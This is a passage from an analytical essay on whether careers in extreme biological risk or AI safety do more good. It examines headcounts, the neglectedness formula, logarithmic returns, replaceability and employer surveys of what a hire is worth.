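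Wastewater monitoring is harder to classify because engineers can take the same kind of sample for different reasons. A city engineer might test sewage for viruses that health officials already know about, while an engineer at SecureBio, a non-profit, reads all the genetic material in a sample to look for pathogens nobody thought to test for. The narrow rules count only the SecureBio engineer. A count under those rules may soon miss a good deal of equivalent work, because the US president's budget for 2026 set aside $50 million for a similar project called "Biothreat Radar", and an outsider making a list might never learn the names of the government engineers who built it.

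A hospital epidemiologist spends most of the week tracing infections from ward to ward. This is not usually described as work on extreme risk, and some people would not count it as pandemic prevention. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, quoted by Lewis for 80,000 Hours, gives a reason to include it. In a catastrophic outbreak, the sick would go to the same hospitals, and doctors would depend on the same systems for diagnosis and treatment. If those systems are weak, even specialists who foresaw the outbreak will have trouble containing it. But the same reasoning applies to nurses and laboratory technicians, and counting everyone it covers would bring most of medicine into the field.

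DNA screening, by contrast, is highly specific work, but some of the people who do it are hard to count. Companies make DNA to order, and a screener checks whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous pathogen. Two organisations in the newsletter, SecureDNA and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, develop screening tools, and their staff meet the narrow rules. An employee of a DNA company who checks orders all day works at least as directly on the problem. The contractor who estimated world spending could not find out who pays for the industry's screening consortium and guessed, with little confidence, that the member companies do. A count based on philanthropic grants will miss the screeners who work for DNA companies.

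A diplomat who negotiates over the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, works directly on preventing deliberate attacks, but would fail the full-time rule if they also covered other treaties. Staff in the treaty's own support unit meet the rule. According to 80,000 Hours, the unit had around three full-time staff in 2020 and a smaller budget than a typical McDonald's, for a treaty that 183 countries had ratified. The treaty's 2018 meeting had to end a day early because money ran out. The unit's size may well have changed since 2020.

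The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people at its height, after the Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention's three-person support unit could not be expected to detect a programme of that size, and it has no power to inspect. Intelligence agencies do look for such programmes, but their analysts are unlikely to appear in public counts of people working on pandemic prevention.

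The narrow count probably misses more people in government than anywhere else. Lewis listed more than a dozen US agencies and offices with relevant work, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to the FBI's directorate for weapons of mass destruction, and warned that many of their jobs would not focus solely on extreme risks. The full-time rule excludes everyone in those jobs, even people who spend most of their week on engineered pathogens.

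### One funder's definition

The narrow definition also has critics within biosecurity. Filippa Lentzos is a social scientist at King's College London who specialises in biosafety and biological arms control (Future of Life Institute, *Filippa Lentzos on Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*). In a 2019 article, she asked whether "splashy philanthropy" would lead the field to focus on the wrong risks. She was referring to Coefficient Giving, and she thought the catastrophes it was concerned about were extremely unlikely in the near term. If she is right, the 160 are the people who share one funder's priorities, and there may be so few of them only because most experts have considered the same risks and chosen to work on others.

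This criticism has some merit, because the person who counted the 160 works for that funder. The 2024 spending estimate, which the funder commissioned, has a similar weakness. It found that a little under 4 per cent of foundation money for biosecurity, about $38 million a year, went to the areas that matter most for extreme risk. But the contractor mainly added up grants from funders close to effective altruism, so an identical project funded by the Wellcome Trust would have gone into another category. The contractor also thought that effective altruists supplied more than 80 per cent of philanthropic money for extreme biological risk, but this method made a high share likely.

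The field also looks small because only work on the most severe events is counted. Lewis proposed, as a rough guide, that an event begins to threaten civilisation when it kills about a tenth of humanity. He therefore left out antibiotic resistance, for which one worst-case model gives 100 million deaths over 35 years. Foundations spend about $114 million a year on resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs, three times the contractor's figure for extreme risks. A lower threshold would add researchers who work on drug resistance to the count, and the field would look much less neglected. Lewis acknowledged that his threshold was highly controversial.

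Defenders of the narrow count reply that general work often misses engineered threats, for reasons that are mostly practical rather than moral. Health agencies mostly notice an outbreak when people fall ill, so a pathogen designed to spread for years without symptoms could go undetected. Vaccines usually protect against particular pathogens, and someone could alter a virus to evade them. Some companies sell synthetic DNA without checking the order or the buyer, which better flu preparation wouldn't change.

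The Coefficient Giving writer also offers a historical explanation, which is that public health specialists have tended to treat engineered pathogens as somebody else's job, while many people in biodefence have prepared for battlefield weapons and paid less attention to ones that could spread worldwide. If that is accurate, a threat can be neglected even though two large, well-funded professions work on related problems.

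The reply is convincing about the gaps, but it doesn't show that anyone is likely to exploit them, which is the point Lentzos disputes. Lewis thought that most disagreement between the two camps was about likelihood. In his experience, conventional experts agreed that the collapse of civilisation would be terrible, but thought it incredibly remote. A reader who sides with them can accept that about 160 people work on extreme biological risk and still think that is enough.

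The contractor also worried that a specialist group can have blind spots. Most funders concentrate on natural, flu-like outbreaks, while effective altruists concentrate on engineered airborne viruses that kill a large share of those infected. Both groups might give too little attention to smallpox and drug-resistant strains of familiar diseases. Counting the people who worry about one kind of scenario won't show whether there is a shortage of people in another.

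Inglesby wanted more people to work on extreme risks but thought they should do so inside the larger field. He feared that specialists who kept apart would lose credibility with scientists fighting diseases that kill people now, and he doubted that a lasting profession devoted only to catastrophic biological risk would emerge. Under his approach, the narrow count would be a poor measure of progress. If a thousand public health staff each spent one day a week on engineered outbreaks, they would add the equivalent of 200 full-time workers, more than the whole specialist field of 160, but the count would not rise.

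## Does a small field make one more person more valuable?

The second step in the argument for entering these fields is that one more person adds more where few people already work. Career advisers usually defend this claim with the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, which Coefficient Giving created and 80,000 Hours later turned into a formula.

### The formula

The formula appears in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability". It splits the good that one more person does into three ratios:

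- Importance is the good done per share of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the share of the problem solved per proportional increase in effort.
- Neglectedness is the proportional increase in effort per extra person.

Multiplying them cancels the share solved and the proportional increase, which leaves the good done per extra person.

Neglectedness in this sense is 1/N, where N is the number of people already working in the field. One more person in a field of 160 increases its effort by 1/160, or 0.63 per cent. In a field of 1,100, the increase is 0.09 per cent.

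80,000 Hours judges a problem's tractability by asking what share of it would be solved if effort doubled. This question replaced a qualitative score, according to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*. Doubling the effort might reduce the damage by 10 to 100 per cent where progress is easy, but might solve only another 1 per cent of the problem where progress is slow.

A small field has an advantage only if returns diminish. The 1/N is just arithmetic, so it can't show by itself that small fields are better. Suppose every worker achieves as much as the one before. Doubling a field of 1,000 then adds 1,000 people's work, while doubling a field of 10 adds 10 people's. By this definition the larger field is 100 times as tractable, which cancels its disadvantage in neglectedness, so a newcomer does the same good in either field.

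### Logarithmic returns

How quickly returns diminish is an empirical question, but 80,000 Hours thinks the pattern is most likely logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of effort brings the same amount of progress. Going from 100 people to 200 would then achieve as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, with a tenth as many recruits. Under this model, total progress in a field of N people is k log(N) plus a constant, where k depends on the problem. Tractability stays the same as the field grows, but one more person adds only about k/N, which is half as much in a field twice the size.

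The main argument that one more person is more valuable in a small field comes from *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015) by Owen Cotton-Barratt, who also developed the formula. Suppose a field has ten problems that take one person-year each, ten that take ten, and ten that take a hundred. If all thirty are equally valuable and people solve the easiest first, the first ten take 10 person-years in total, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000. Each batch does the same amount of good but takes ten times the effort of the one before, so the returns to effort are logarithmic.

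Researchers rarely know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also modelled a field that works on all its problems at once. In a simulation with 100 problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last, doubling total effort from 1,000 units to 2,000 reduced the value of further work by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9. He suspected that the difference arose because the model runs out of problems, whereas real fields tend to find more questions as they grow.

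The real-world evidence comes from other fields. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate scientific discoveries had arrived at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. New drug approvals in the United States follow a similar pattern, though there may be other reasons for that. Cotton-Barratt also cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in young ones. AI safety and extreme biological risk are both young, so the square-root pattern may fit them better. Under that pattern, the value of one more person is inversely proportional to the square root of the field's size, so a field has to quadruple before that value halves.

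### 1,100 people against 160

The counts discussed in the two previous sections were 1,100 people in AI safety and 160 in extreme biological risk. If the two problems are equally important and equally tractable, one more person adds 6.9 times as much (1,100/160) in biological risk as in AI safety. If doubling either field would solve 1 per cent of its problem, a newcomer would solve about 0.009 per cent of the biological problem or 0.0013 per cent of the AI problem.

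The factor of 6.9 depends on logarithmic returns and on the count of 160. The table varies both. It assumes that the two fields follow the same curve and differ only in their position on it. The broad count of people in biosecurity is set at 10,000, a round number for the "thousands" who work on pandemics in general.

| Marginal value falls with | Advantage of extreme biological risk (160) over AI safety (1,100) | Advantage of AI safety (1,100) over broad biosecurity (10,000) |
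|---|---|---|
| the square root of N | 2.6 times | 3.0 times |
| N (logarithmic returns) | 6.9 times | 9.1 times |
| the square of N | 47 times | 83 times |

With the broad count, the ranking reverses in every row, so someone could recommend either field by choosing whom to count. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones, and that importance and neglectedness must refer to the same problem. Someone who counts 160 people should therefore include only the harm from extreme outbreaks, while someone who counts 10,000 should also include the harm from ordinary ones. Including that extra harm makes the problem more important, which offsets some of the reversal.

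People outside the narrow count may still be helping to solve the narrow problem. For example, few scientists work directly on the causes of ageing, but 80,000 Hours thinks most of the progress probably comes from biomedical research in general. It counts only direct effort and then lowers the tractability score, since others will already have tried many promising approaches. If a tenth of general pandemic work also helps against extreme outbreaks, the smaller field effectively has about 1,140 people, and its advantage over AI safety disappears. AI safety also has uncounted helpers, such as academics and security engineers, so a fair comparison would include such people in both fields.

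Cotton-Barratt's law also concerns all the effort a field has ever received, whereas a headcount covers only the present. In a field that has long grown by 21 per cent a year, the total work so far is about 5.8 times this year's. At 10 per cent a year, it is 11 times. If AI safety grew at 21 per cent and extreme biological risk at 10 per cent, a rate chosen only for illustration, they would have about 6,300 and 1,760 person-years behind them, and the factor of 6.9 would shrink to 3.6.

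Even a factor of 6.9 is a small difference by 80,000 Hours' own standards. Its scoring system adds two points for every factor of ten, so 6.9 is worth 1.7 points. 80,000 Hours treats differences of three points or less as closer calls, and has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when the difference reaches four points, a factor of 100, which is more than even the factor of 47 in the table.

Assuming that the two problems are equally important also favors biosecurity. At the midpoints of Ajeya's estimates, the risk of existential catastrophe is 12.5 times as large from AI as from biology. Dividing that by 6.9 means that one more person would do 1.8 times as much good in AI safety as in biosecurity, if the problems are equally tractable. The generalists she would like to see move would therefore do at least as much good in biosecurity only if it is at least 1.8 times as tractable. That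 seems quite possible, given biosecurity's better-established methods, but the judgement then depends mostly on tractability, which nobody has measured.

### What growth does to the value of joining

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that the number of technical staff in AI safety grows by 21 per cent a year. If returns are logarithmic, the value of one more person would halve in about 3.6 years at that rate. The same analysis gives about 30 per cent a year for non-technical work, which would halve the value in 2.6 years. For the whole field, growth estimates range from 17 to 40 per cent a year, which gives halving times of 4.4 to 2.1 years.

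A student might be choosing between starting work now and doing a four-year doctorate first. At 21 per cent annual growth, a year of the same work would be worth 47 per cent as much after the doctorate as it is today. On this reasoning alone, the doctorate would have to more than double what the student can achieve each year, even before counting the four years of work given up. This is a good reason to start early, but it depends on the growth rate being right. It is little help in choosing between the fields, because biosecurity may be growing quickly too. If extreme biological risk stayed at 160 people while AI safety kept growing, the advantage of 6.9 would double in 3.6 years.

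Growth also makes a field's past success a poor guide to what one more person would add. Suppose the second person to join a field added half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The first 1,100 people would then have added, on average, about 7.6 times as much as the next person could.

However, early entrants may deserve credit for some of the field's growth. Feng, in a post criticising the use of neglectedness, notes that funding an overlooked area can draw other donors' attention to it. A researcher who founds a group or trains others may have a similar effect. If the field would have grown anyway, the researcher is mostly recruiting people whom somebody else would have recruited later.

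### Fields that are too small to work well

As a field grows, the value of adding one more person may rise before it starts to fall. Saulius Šimčikas used to think it an advantage that almost nobody worked on the welfare of baitfish or of rodents fed to pet snakes, but in *A cause can be too neglected* (2020) he explains that he came to see a drawback. People who start on a new problem have to build up the basic knowledge themselves. Their first organisation employs only beginners, so it has no experienced mentors, and donors may never have heard of the problem. By contrast, somebody who wants to expand suicide hotlines can fund existing organisations and learn from people who already run them.

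One reader replied that tractability should already account for this, since a small increase in effort solves little of the problem until the set-up costs are covered. Šimčikas agreed that the formula is still true by definition, but found it confusing to apply to new causes and thought it easier to ask directly what he could do. Another reader suggested measuring neglectedness for an investment of a particular size, because a large investment might cover the set-up costs when a small one would not.

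The objection is much weaker for extreme biological risk, a field of 160 people, than for baitfish, because the field already has organisations, experienced staff and a large funder. Set-up work matters more for mirror bacteria, which only about ten people work on full-time, but a newcomer would still have a specialist fund and a published scientific warning to build on.

Cotton-Barratt also expected his law to fail at the start of a field, but he thought early work would achieve more than the law predicts, not less. Both views could be right about different fields. A new field may progress quickly if its first task is to read the existing literature and write a warning, but it may achieve nothing for years if it has to build a laboratory.

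Feng goes further, arguing that returns in most real cases follow an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. The main example is solar power. Investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, reached $386 billion in the first half of 2025, but solar supplied only about 7 per cent of the world's electricity. Feng thinks more investment would speed up cost reductions and encourage complementary industries such as grid storage, so a donor who avoids solar because it is crowded may miss the years when returns grow fastest.

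This is a good reason not to rule out a large field, but the falling cost of solar panels doesn't by itself show rising returns. With many products, each doubling of production cuts the cost by a fixed percentage, so each further unit cuts it by less than the one before. Cotton-Barratt treats this pattern as an example of logarithmic returns. Returns can still rise if there is a threshold, such as the price at which solar becomes cheaper than coal and buyers switch. Politics has thresholds too, since a campaign that wins 49 per cent of a legislature may change no law until it wins a few more votes. AI governance probably has more such thresholds than technical research does.

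*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a more extreme case, which it calls clustered value. Work on some problems yields almost no benefit until somebody completes the whole solution. Developing a vaccine is one example, and AI safety might be another if a nearly safe system is as dangerous as an unsafe one. If the solution takes a fixed amount of work, each hour contributes equally, whether the worker joins early or late.

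Expected returns can still be roughly logarithmic when the actual result is all or nothing, if nobody knows how much work the solution will take. Suppose it is equally likely to take 100, 1,000 or 10,000 person-years. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds the same chance of success. Cotton-Barratt makes this argument for single problems of unknown difficulty. It fails when people know something about how much is needed. Early in 2020 nobody had yet spent money on a COVID-19 vaccine, but the second million dollars was worth less than the second hundred billion, because a $2 million programme could not have vaccinated the world.

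Technical AI safety seems closer to the case of unknown difficulty, and its researchers disagree widely about what a solution would look like. Much of the work on extreme pandemics has more predictable costs. Protecting twice as many essential workers takes about twice as many respirators, so returns to that project may stay roughly constant until everyone who needs a respirator has one. For such a project, the amount still needed is a better guide to the value of one more person than the number of people already in the field.

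### Fields that are small for a good reason

A field may also be small because people can do little about the problem. Ageing contributes to almost two thirds of the world's ill health, yet only a handful of institutes study how to prevent its causes. 80,000 Hours says one reason is that many scientists believe the problem is very hard. It accepts that neglect is a good sign only when people neglect a problem for bad reasons.

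The formula can allow for this with a lower tractability score, but 80,000 Hours says tractability is typically the hardest of its factors to judge, because it requires predicting the future and relies on judgement calls where solutions don't exist yet. Extreme biological risk loses its 6.9-fold advantage if doubling its effort would solve less than about 15 per cent as much of the problem as doubling AI safety's would. Adjacent tractability scores in 80,000 Hours' table differ by a factor of ten, so an error of one row is enough to reverse the result.

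A field's size also means little unless we know how much work there is to do. *Against neglectedness* points out that building a sound system of global governance would take far more work than eliminating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, so returns should diminish more slowly in governance. It objects to 80,000 Hours treating the US government's $8 billion a year of spending on climate change as a drawback in itself. The objection is fair, because a field with 1,100 people may have hardly begun its work, while one with 160 may already have somebody on each of its best projects. However, the Coefficient Giving writer's list of ten projects in need of leaders suggests that biosecurity has not reached that point.

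Other people's choices matter too, because they may reflect good judgement. Suppose everyone who could work on either problem shared the same values, knew the facts and went wherever one more person would do the most good. They would keep moving until a newcomer did equal good in each field. With logarithmic returns and equal tractability, a problem ten times as important would end up with ten times as many people. A newcomer could not then use a field's size to decide where to go, and a problem nobody worked on would probably be a bad choice.

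The world as a whole doesn't work like that. *Against neglectedness* reports that on a list of 76 British animal charities, only four seemed to focus on factory farming, which most effective altruists consider by far the most important near-term problem in that area. People also have different values. 80,000 Hours argues that someone who cares about an issue many times more than the average person can expect to do correspondingly more good, by their own standards, by working on it. It believes society greatly undervalues future generations. If that is why few people work on a problem, the small number is better evidence than a headcount alone that one more person would be valuable, at least for those who share that concern for the future.

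This reply works when comparing AI safety or biosecurity with the rest of the world's problems. It is less convincing when comparing the two fields with each other, because Coefficient Giving is a main funder of both and uses this same framework. In 2025 its AI commitments were about 5.4 times its biosecurity grants, not far from the ratio of the headcounts. If it divided the money well, the next dollar does about as much good in either field, and the difference in size is deliberate.

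Funders' priorities may not explain the number of workers. AI companies pay their own safety staff regardless of what foundations think, and biosecurity leaders say their field has money but lacks people who can run large projects. Biosecurity's small headcount may therefore reflect a shortage of suitable recruits more than anyone's view of how many it needs. Such a shortage is a better reason for a capable person to join than the headcount alone.

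### Counting size twice

In conversation, people call a problem tractable if one more person could easily make progress on it. But progress is often easy partly because few people have tried, so this judgement already reflects neglectedness. Multiplying it by 1/N counts the size of the field twice. With logarithmic returns, this would turn an advantage of 6.9 into one of 47, as if marginal value fell with the square of N.

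80,000 Hours acknowledges that its informal framework risks double counting. Its definition by doubling avoids the problem, because doubling a field of 1,100 takes 1,100 people and doubling a field of 160 takes only 160. A reader who already has a good estimate of what one more person would achieve doesn't need to split it into tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours considers it sensible to compare costs and results directly for well-studied health programmes. It uses the formula mainly where such data are missing, as in original research or political advocacy, which make up much of the work in both fields.

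*Against neglectedness* rejects the formula even when people apply it correctly. If nobody works on a problem, any effort is an infinite proportional increase, and tractability has no defined value. The essay also argues that quantities that cancel out give no information about the result. In its example, a donor who adds $100 to a charity that has already received $100,000 increases its funds by 0.1 per cent. Another donor who gives $200 after the charity has received $1 million increases them by only 0.02 per cent, although the gift is twice as large.

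80,000 Hours replied to an early draft of the essay that tractability here is an elasticity, which in economics means a ratio of two proportional changes. Price elasticity, for instance, is the percentage change in sales when a price rises by 1 per cent. The essay responds that calling tractability an elasticity doesn't fix the equation.

The reply seems mostly right, because cancelling is harmless. A driver can multiply fuel per kilometre by kilometres per trip to get fuel per trip. The kilometres cancel, but the calculation is still useful if those two numbers are easier to find. Division by zero is a problem for entirely new causes, but AI safety and biosecurity already have resources. The example of the two gifts is a more serious objection. If the charity distributes bed nets at a constant cost, $200 buys twice as many nets as $100, however much others gave before. The formula gives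 the right answer only if the user makes tractability ten times higher for the second gift. Someone who leaves tractability unchanged has assumed logarithmic returns, perhaps without noticing.

### People and money

All these calculations treat each additional person as interchangeable, which is more reasonable for dollars than for people. Feng points out that money moves quickly from one use to another, while skills differ and take time to develop. One area may have plenty of money but lack a particular kind of expert, and another may have few staff because nobody has found useful work for more. Feng wants career advisers to ask what is holding a field back before they ask how many people it has.

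*Against neglectedness* argues that a small number of people doing unusual things solve a disproportionate share of problems. Because these people's abilities may not transfer between fields, the paper proposes comparing particular people in particular fields. An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that the framework already includes personal fit, which can make up to a 100-fold difference between problems.

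That reply is largely a concession. If fit can matter by a factor of 100, a factor of 6.9 should rarely decide anyone's career. 80,000 Hours also says that the top performers within a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. An excellent machine-learning researcher who would be a mediocre biosecurity project manager should probably stay in AI. Size is a better guide for people who would be about equally good in either field, such as some of the generalists Ajeya had in mind, and an even better one for donors, whose own skills matter much less.

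Funding can also change how valuable one more person is. One comment on *Against neglectedness* suggests measuring a field's effective resources as the square root of its funding times the square root of its talent. If funding rises fivefold while the staff stays the same, effective resources rise by a factor of about 2.2, and so does the amount that one more person adds to them. Under logarithmic returns, however, each additional unit of effective resources is then worth 2.2 times less, so the value of one more person stays the same. On this model, the common claim that new money makes recruits more valuable holds only if returns diminish more slowly than logarithmically, in which case the small field's advantage is also smaller than 6.9.

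### If the risks are smaller than advisers think

A problem's importance multiplies the other factors that determine the value of one more person, so a small field may be the right size if people overstate the risk. Filippa Lentzos's criticism of Coefficient Giving implies that they do.

Uncertainty about the size of the risk is far larger than any difference in headcount. The forecasting tournament's median estimates of the risk of human extinction from a biological event differed by a factor of 500. If returns are logarithmic and the willingness to devote people to a problem is fixed, the right size of a field is proportional to the problem's importance. By that rule, if 160 people were the right number for an extinction risk of 1 in 100, the right number for a risk of 1 in 50,000 would be less than one. Few people would apply the rule that literally, because these specialists also help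 prevent disasters that fall well short of extinction, and the forecasters disagreed much less about those.

Moral views also affect the ranking. Someone who gives future generations less weight than 80,000 Hours does, or who distrusts arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous benefit, will place both problems lower.

If advisers have overstated the risks from AI and from biology by the same factor, the comparison between the two fields doesn't change. But a problem outside both, such as malaria or factory farming, may then be the better choice, even though more people already work on it.

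## Would someone else have done the job?

A neglected field can still have many applicants for each job, so neglectedness differs from replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have done the same work. *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* describes its writer's applications for about 25 jobs linked to effective altruism since the start of the year. Each job attracted hundreds of candidates, and one attracted more than 1,200, more than the number of people McAleese counted in all of AI safety. If the runner-up for such a job would do it nearly as well, the person hired may add little, even in a small field.

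### How the argument began

William MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, argued in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014) that people can typically do more good by earning a lot and donating than by working for a charity. He imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. If she turned the job down, the charity would hire someone slightly less efficient, who might save nine, so by taking it she would save one extra life a week. She would be much harder to replace as a donor, because whoever took a high-paying job in her place would probably give little away. Her donations would pay for charity workers who would not otherwise be hired.

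To estimate the size of the effect, MacAskill assumes that half of the benefit would happen anyway, and that a donor could fund two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined. He multiplies 2 by 10, doubles the result for replaceability, and concludes that the donor makes 40 times as much difference. If he had assumed that nine tenths of the benefit would happen anyway, the answer would have been 200. Most of the 40 comes from picking a better charity, and the doubling for replaceability is based on a guess.

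The paper concedes in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complicated. MacAskill's co-founder, Todd (2012), had already worked on this complication in his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* He calls comparing a person only with their replacement the "Simple Analysis". But the replacement would have left a gap elsewhere, which somebody else might have filled, so his "Sophisticated Analysis" considers every step in the chain.

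80,000 Hours nevertheless sometimes gave people the simple version, suggesting that the direct impact of a job is typically close to zero, and used this as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), it apologised, worried that it had put some people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including its own. Its later position is that people do achieve less than they seem to, but nobody knows how much less, and half of a large benefit or harm is still large. Taking a job can still make a difference because the post might otherwise have stayed empty, the runner-up might have been much worse, and a rejected runner-up can go and do something else useful.

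### One post and two candidates

Suppose an employer's first choice for a post is Ruth and the runner-up is Colin. Ruth would do 100 units of good in the post and 40 in her next-best job. Colin would do 90 in the post and 60 elsewhere.

To estimate what Ruth adds by taking the post, it is better to compare the total she and Colin achieve if she takes it with their total if he does. Crediting her with the full 100 ignores the 90 Colin would have achieved in the post. The simple replaceability answer subtracts that 90 and leaves 10, but it ignores what each of them would do without the post.

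| | Ruth | Colin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth takes the post | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| Colin takes the post | 40 | 90 | 130 |

Ruth therefore adds 30, which is three times the simple answer and less than a third of the naive one.

If neither Colin nor anyone else is good enough for the employer, the post stays empty without Ruth. Colin then does 60 elsewhere whatever she decides, so she adds 100 minus 40, or 60. If she thinks there is a one in three chance that the post would stay empty, she can expect to add 40.

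Todd's chain can change the answer again. Suppose Colin's other job has a runner-up too, Dora, who would do 50 in it and 45 elsewhere. If Ruth takes the post, Colin takes his other job, Dora goes elsewhere, and the three of them do 205. If Ruth declines, Colin takes the post, Dora takes Colin's other job, and the three of them do 180. Ruth now adds 25 by accepting, not much less than before. But if Dora would do only 10 elsewhere, the total is 170 if Ruth accepts and 180 if she declines, so she does harm by accepting.

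Nobody can follow such a chain very far in practice. Whether the employer would fill the post at all often matters most, and 80,000 Hours suggests asking them.

### How far ahead the best candidate is

80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) reports simulations suggesting that even an employer with hundreds of applicants may lack a good substitute for the best one if applicants differ widely in ability. If ability follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap between the best two applicants shrinks as more people apply and levels off at about 0.3 standard deviations. If ability is log-normal, as income roughly is, a few people are far better than everyone else, and the gap widens as the pool grows because a larger pool is more likely to include one of them.

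In the log-normal model, the gap between the best applicant and the runner-up widens as more people apply, but not as a proportion of what the best applicant would do. If the underlying normal curve has a standard deviation of 1, a difference of 0.3 on that curve means that the best applicant does about 1.35 times as much as the runner-up, so the runner-up would do roughly three quarters as much. The best of a thousand applicants is harder to replace than the best of a hundred mainly because she would achieve more in total.

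80,000 Hours was very unsure which model is closer to the truth. It had seen evidence that output is normally distributed even in complex jobs such as a doctor's, but suspected that the best academic researchers far outperform the rest. Applicants may also vary less in ability than people in general, since people who would be terrible at a job seldom apply and overqualified people look for something more senior.

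Employers also misjudge candidates, so some apparent stars are merely lucky. When the writer added random errors to the employer's assessments in the model, the gaps shrank. Such errors seem common even in careful hiring. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recruited research analysts through a long application process and a trial period. Luke Muehlhauser, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Recap* (2019), wrote that in most cases the team had no good sense of who would fit until about two months into the trial.

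How replaceable a hire is also depends on how many people the organisation is hiring. One organisation told 80,000 Hours that its leading candidates were hard to choose between, but it was hiring ten people at once. If any of the ten drops out, the eleventh-best applicant gets the place. In the log-normal model, the gap between the tenth-best and eleventh-best applicants is only a twentieth of the gap between the best two, so the tenth hire is almost perfectly replaceable. The first hire is less replaceable than she would be if the organisation had only one post to fill, because her replacement would be the eleventh-best applicant, not the second-best.

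Some employers hire everyone who meets a certain standard instead of filling a fixed number of posts, so a person they hire displaces nobody. Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to found charities, seems to have been in this position in 2019 but not a year later. According to agent18's *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, it took 17 people in 2019 for about 20 places and would have taken more if it had found better candidates. The next year it received more than ten times as many applications for the same number of places, and it expected to find more suitable people than it had seed grants for. One more good applicant would have added a founder in 2019, but a year later would probably have taken somebody else's place.

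Some AI safety programmes can also take only a fixed number of people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* proposes that these programmes tell rejected applicants if they met the bar but were turned down because the programme or its mentors had no room. Anyone who takes a place in such a programme displaces someone the organisers would have been glad to have.

### Creating a post

Someone who founds an organisation doesn't take a post from a runner-up, but they usually need money and staff that could have done good elsewhere. Suppose Ruth starts a project that nobody else would have started, and does 100 units of good there. She gives up the 40 she would have done in another job, which leaves 60. If her grant would otherwise have paid for a project worth 35, she adds only 25, slightly less than the 30 she would have added by taking the existing post. This makes the founder's case weaker than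 that of MacAskill's donor, who brings new money.

Someone else might also have done a founder's job. When a funder publishes a list of projects and looks for people to lead them, as Coefficient Giving did for biosecurity, another leader may come forward later. The first volunteer then makes the project start earlier and perhaps run better. The value of the earlier start depends on how long the funder would otherwise have waited, which could be a long time if biosecurity is as short of entrepreneurial people as its leaders say.

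### What employers say a hire is worth

In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked leaders of effective altruism organisations how much money would make up for a typical recent hire being unavailable to them or anyone else for three years. *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports median answers of $1 million for a senior hire and $250,000 for a junior one. In 2018, 80,000 Hours asked about a recent hire having to stop work for the next three years. *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports higher medians of $3 million for a senior hire and $450,000 for a junior one.

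The median for senior hires tripled in a year, though the mean fell slightly. Each question had fewer than 30 answers, and in 2018 the 90th percentile for senior hires was roughly fifty times the 10th, so a few respondents can move the median a long way.

These sums were far higher than the salaries, so it was puzzling that the organisations were not hiring faster. In *Recap*, 80,000 Hours says it is quite likely that the answers were wrong. Most people seemed to have thought about them for only a couple of minutes. Losing a colleague is easier to picture than how the team would adapt, or what managers would do with the time they no longer spent supervising.

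Even accurate answers might be of little use to someone looking for a job. An organisation that can raise money whenever it wants has little use for another million dollars, so it may give a high figure because it places a low value on money. The questions were also about people the employer had already found and trained. A new applicant still has to be recruited and trained, and may turn out to be a poor fit.

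Management costs could explain why some candidates really are worth much more to an organisation than others. 80,000 Hours gives an invented example of three candidates who would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 of value a year, each taking up $100,000 worth of a manager's time. After subtracting that cost, they are worth $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best candidate produces only 36 per cent more than the second but is worth five times as much to the organisation. 80,000 Hours advises against relying on the survey figures when making career decisions.

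It also drafted a better question, in which a genie offers an employer a choice between money to spend on any good cause and a new applicant. The applicant would be as far ahead of the next best as the employer's last hire had seemed to be. This question would have measured the gap between a hire and the runner-up much more directly.

In 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, worked with 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism to survey 25 people at a meeting of effective altruism leaders. The organisations asked them how much money would make up for hiring the second-choice candidate instead of the first, and how much would make up for leaving the post empty.

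| Survey | Loss the respondents priced | Junior hire | Senior hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Recent hire unavailable to anyone for three years | $250,000 (median) | $1 million (median) |
| 2018 | Recent hire stops all work for three years | $450,000 (median) | $3 million (median) |
| 2024 | Second choice instead of first | $88,737 (mean) | $455,278 (mean) |
| 2024 | Post left empty | $272,222 (mean) | $1.45 million (mean) |

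The 2024 answers are the closest thing to a measurement of replaceability. On average, settling for the second choice loses about a third as much value as leaving the post empty, so the runner-up would provide about two thirds of the value that the first choice would. The runner-up's share is higher when calculated from the median ratios, at 80 per cent for junior posts and 75 per cent for senior ones. All three shares lie between the half that MacAskill assumed and the nine tenths in his example.

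However, some respondents told Rethink Priorities that the questions were too difficult, and the answers typically varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The organisers chose people with a particular focus on branding and funding, so the results may not hold for a technical AI safety team or a biosecurity laboratory. The results also leave out what the rejected runner-up does next.

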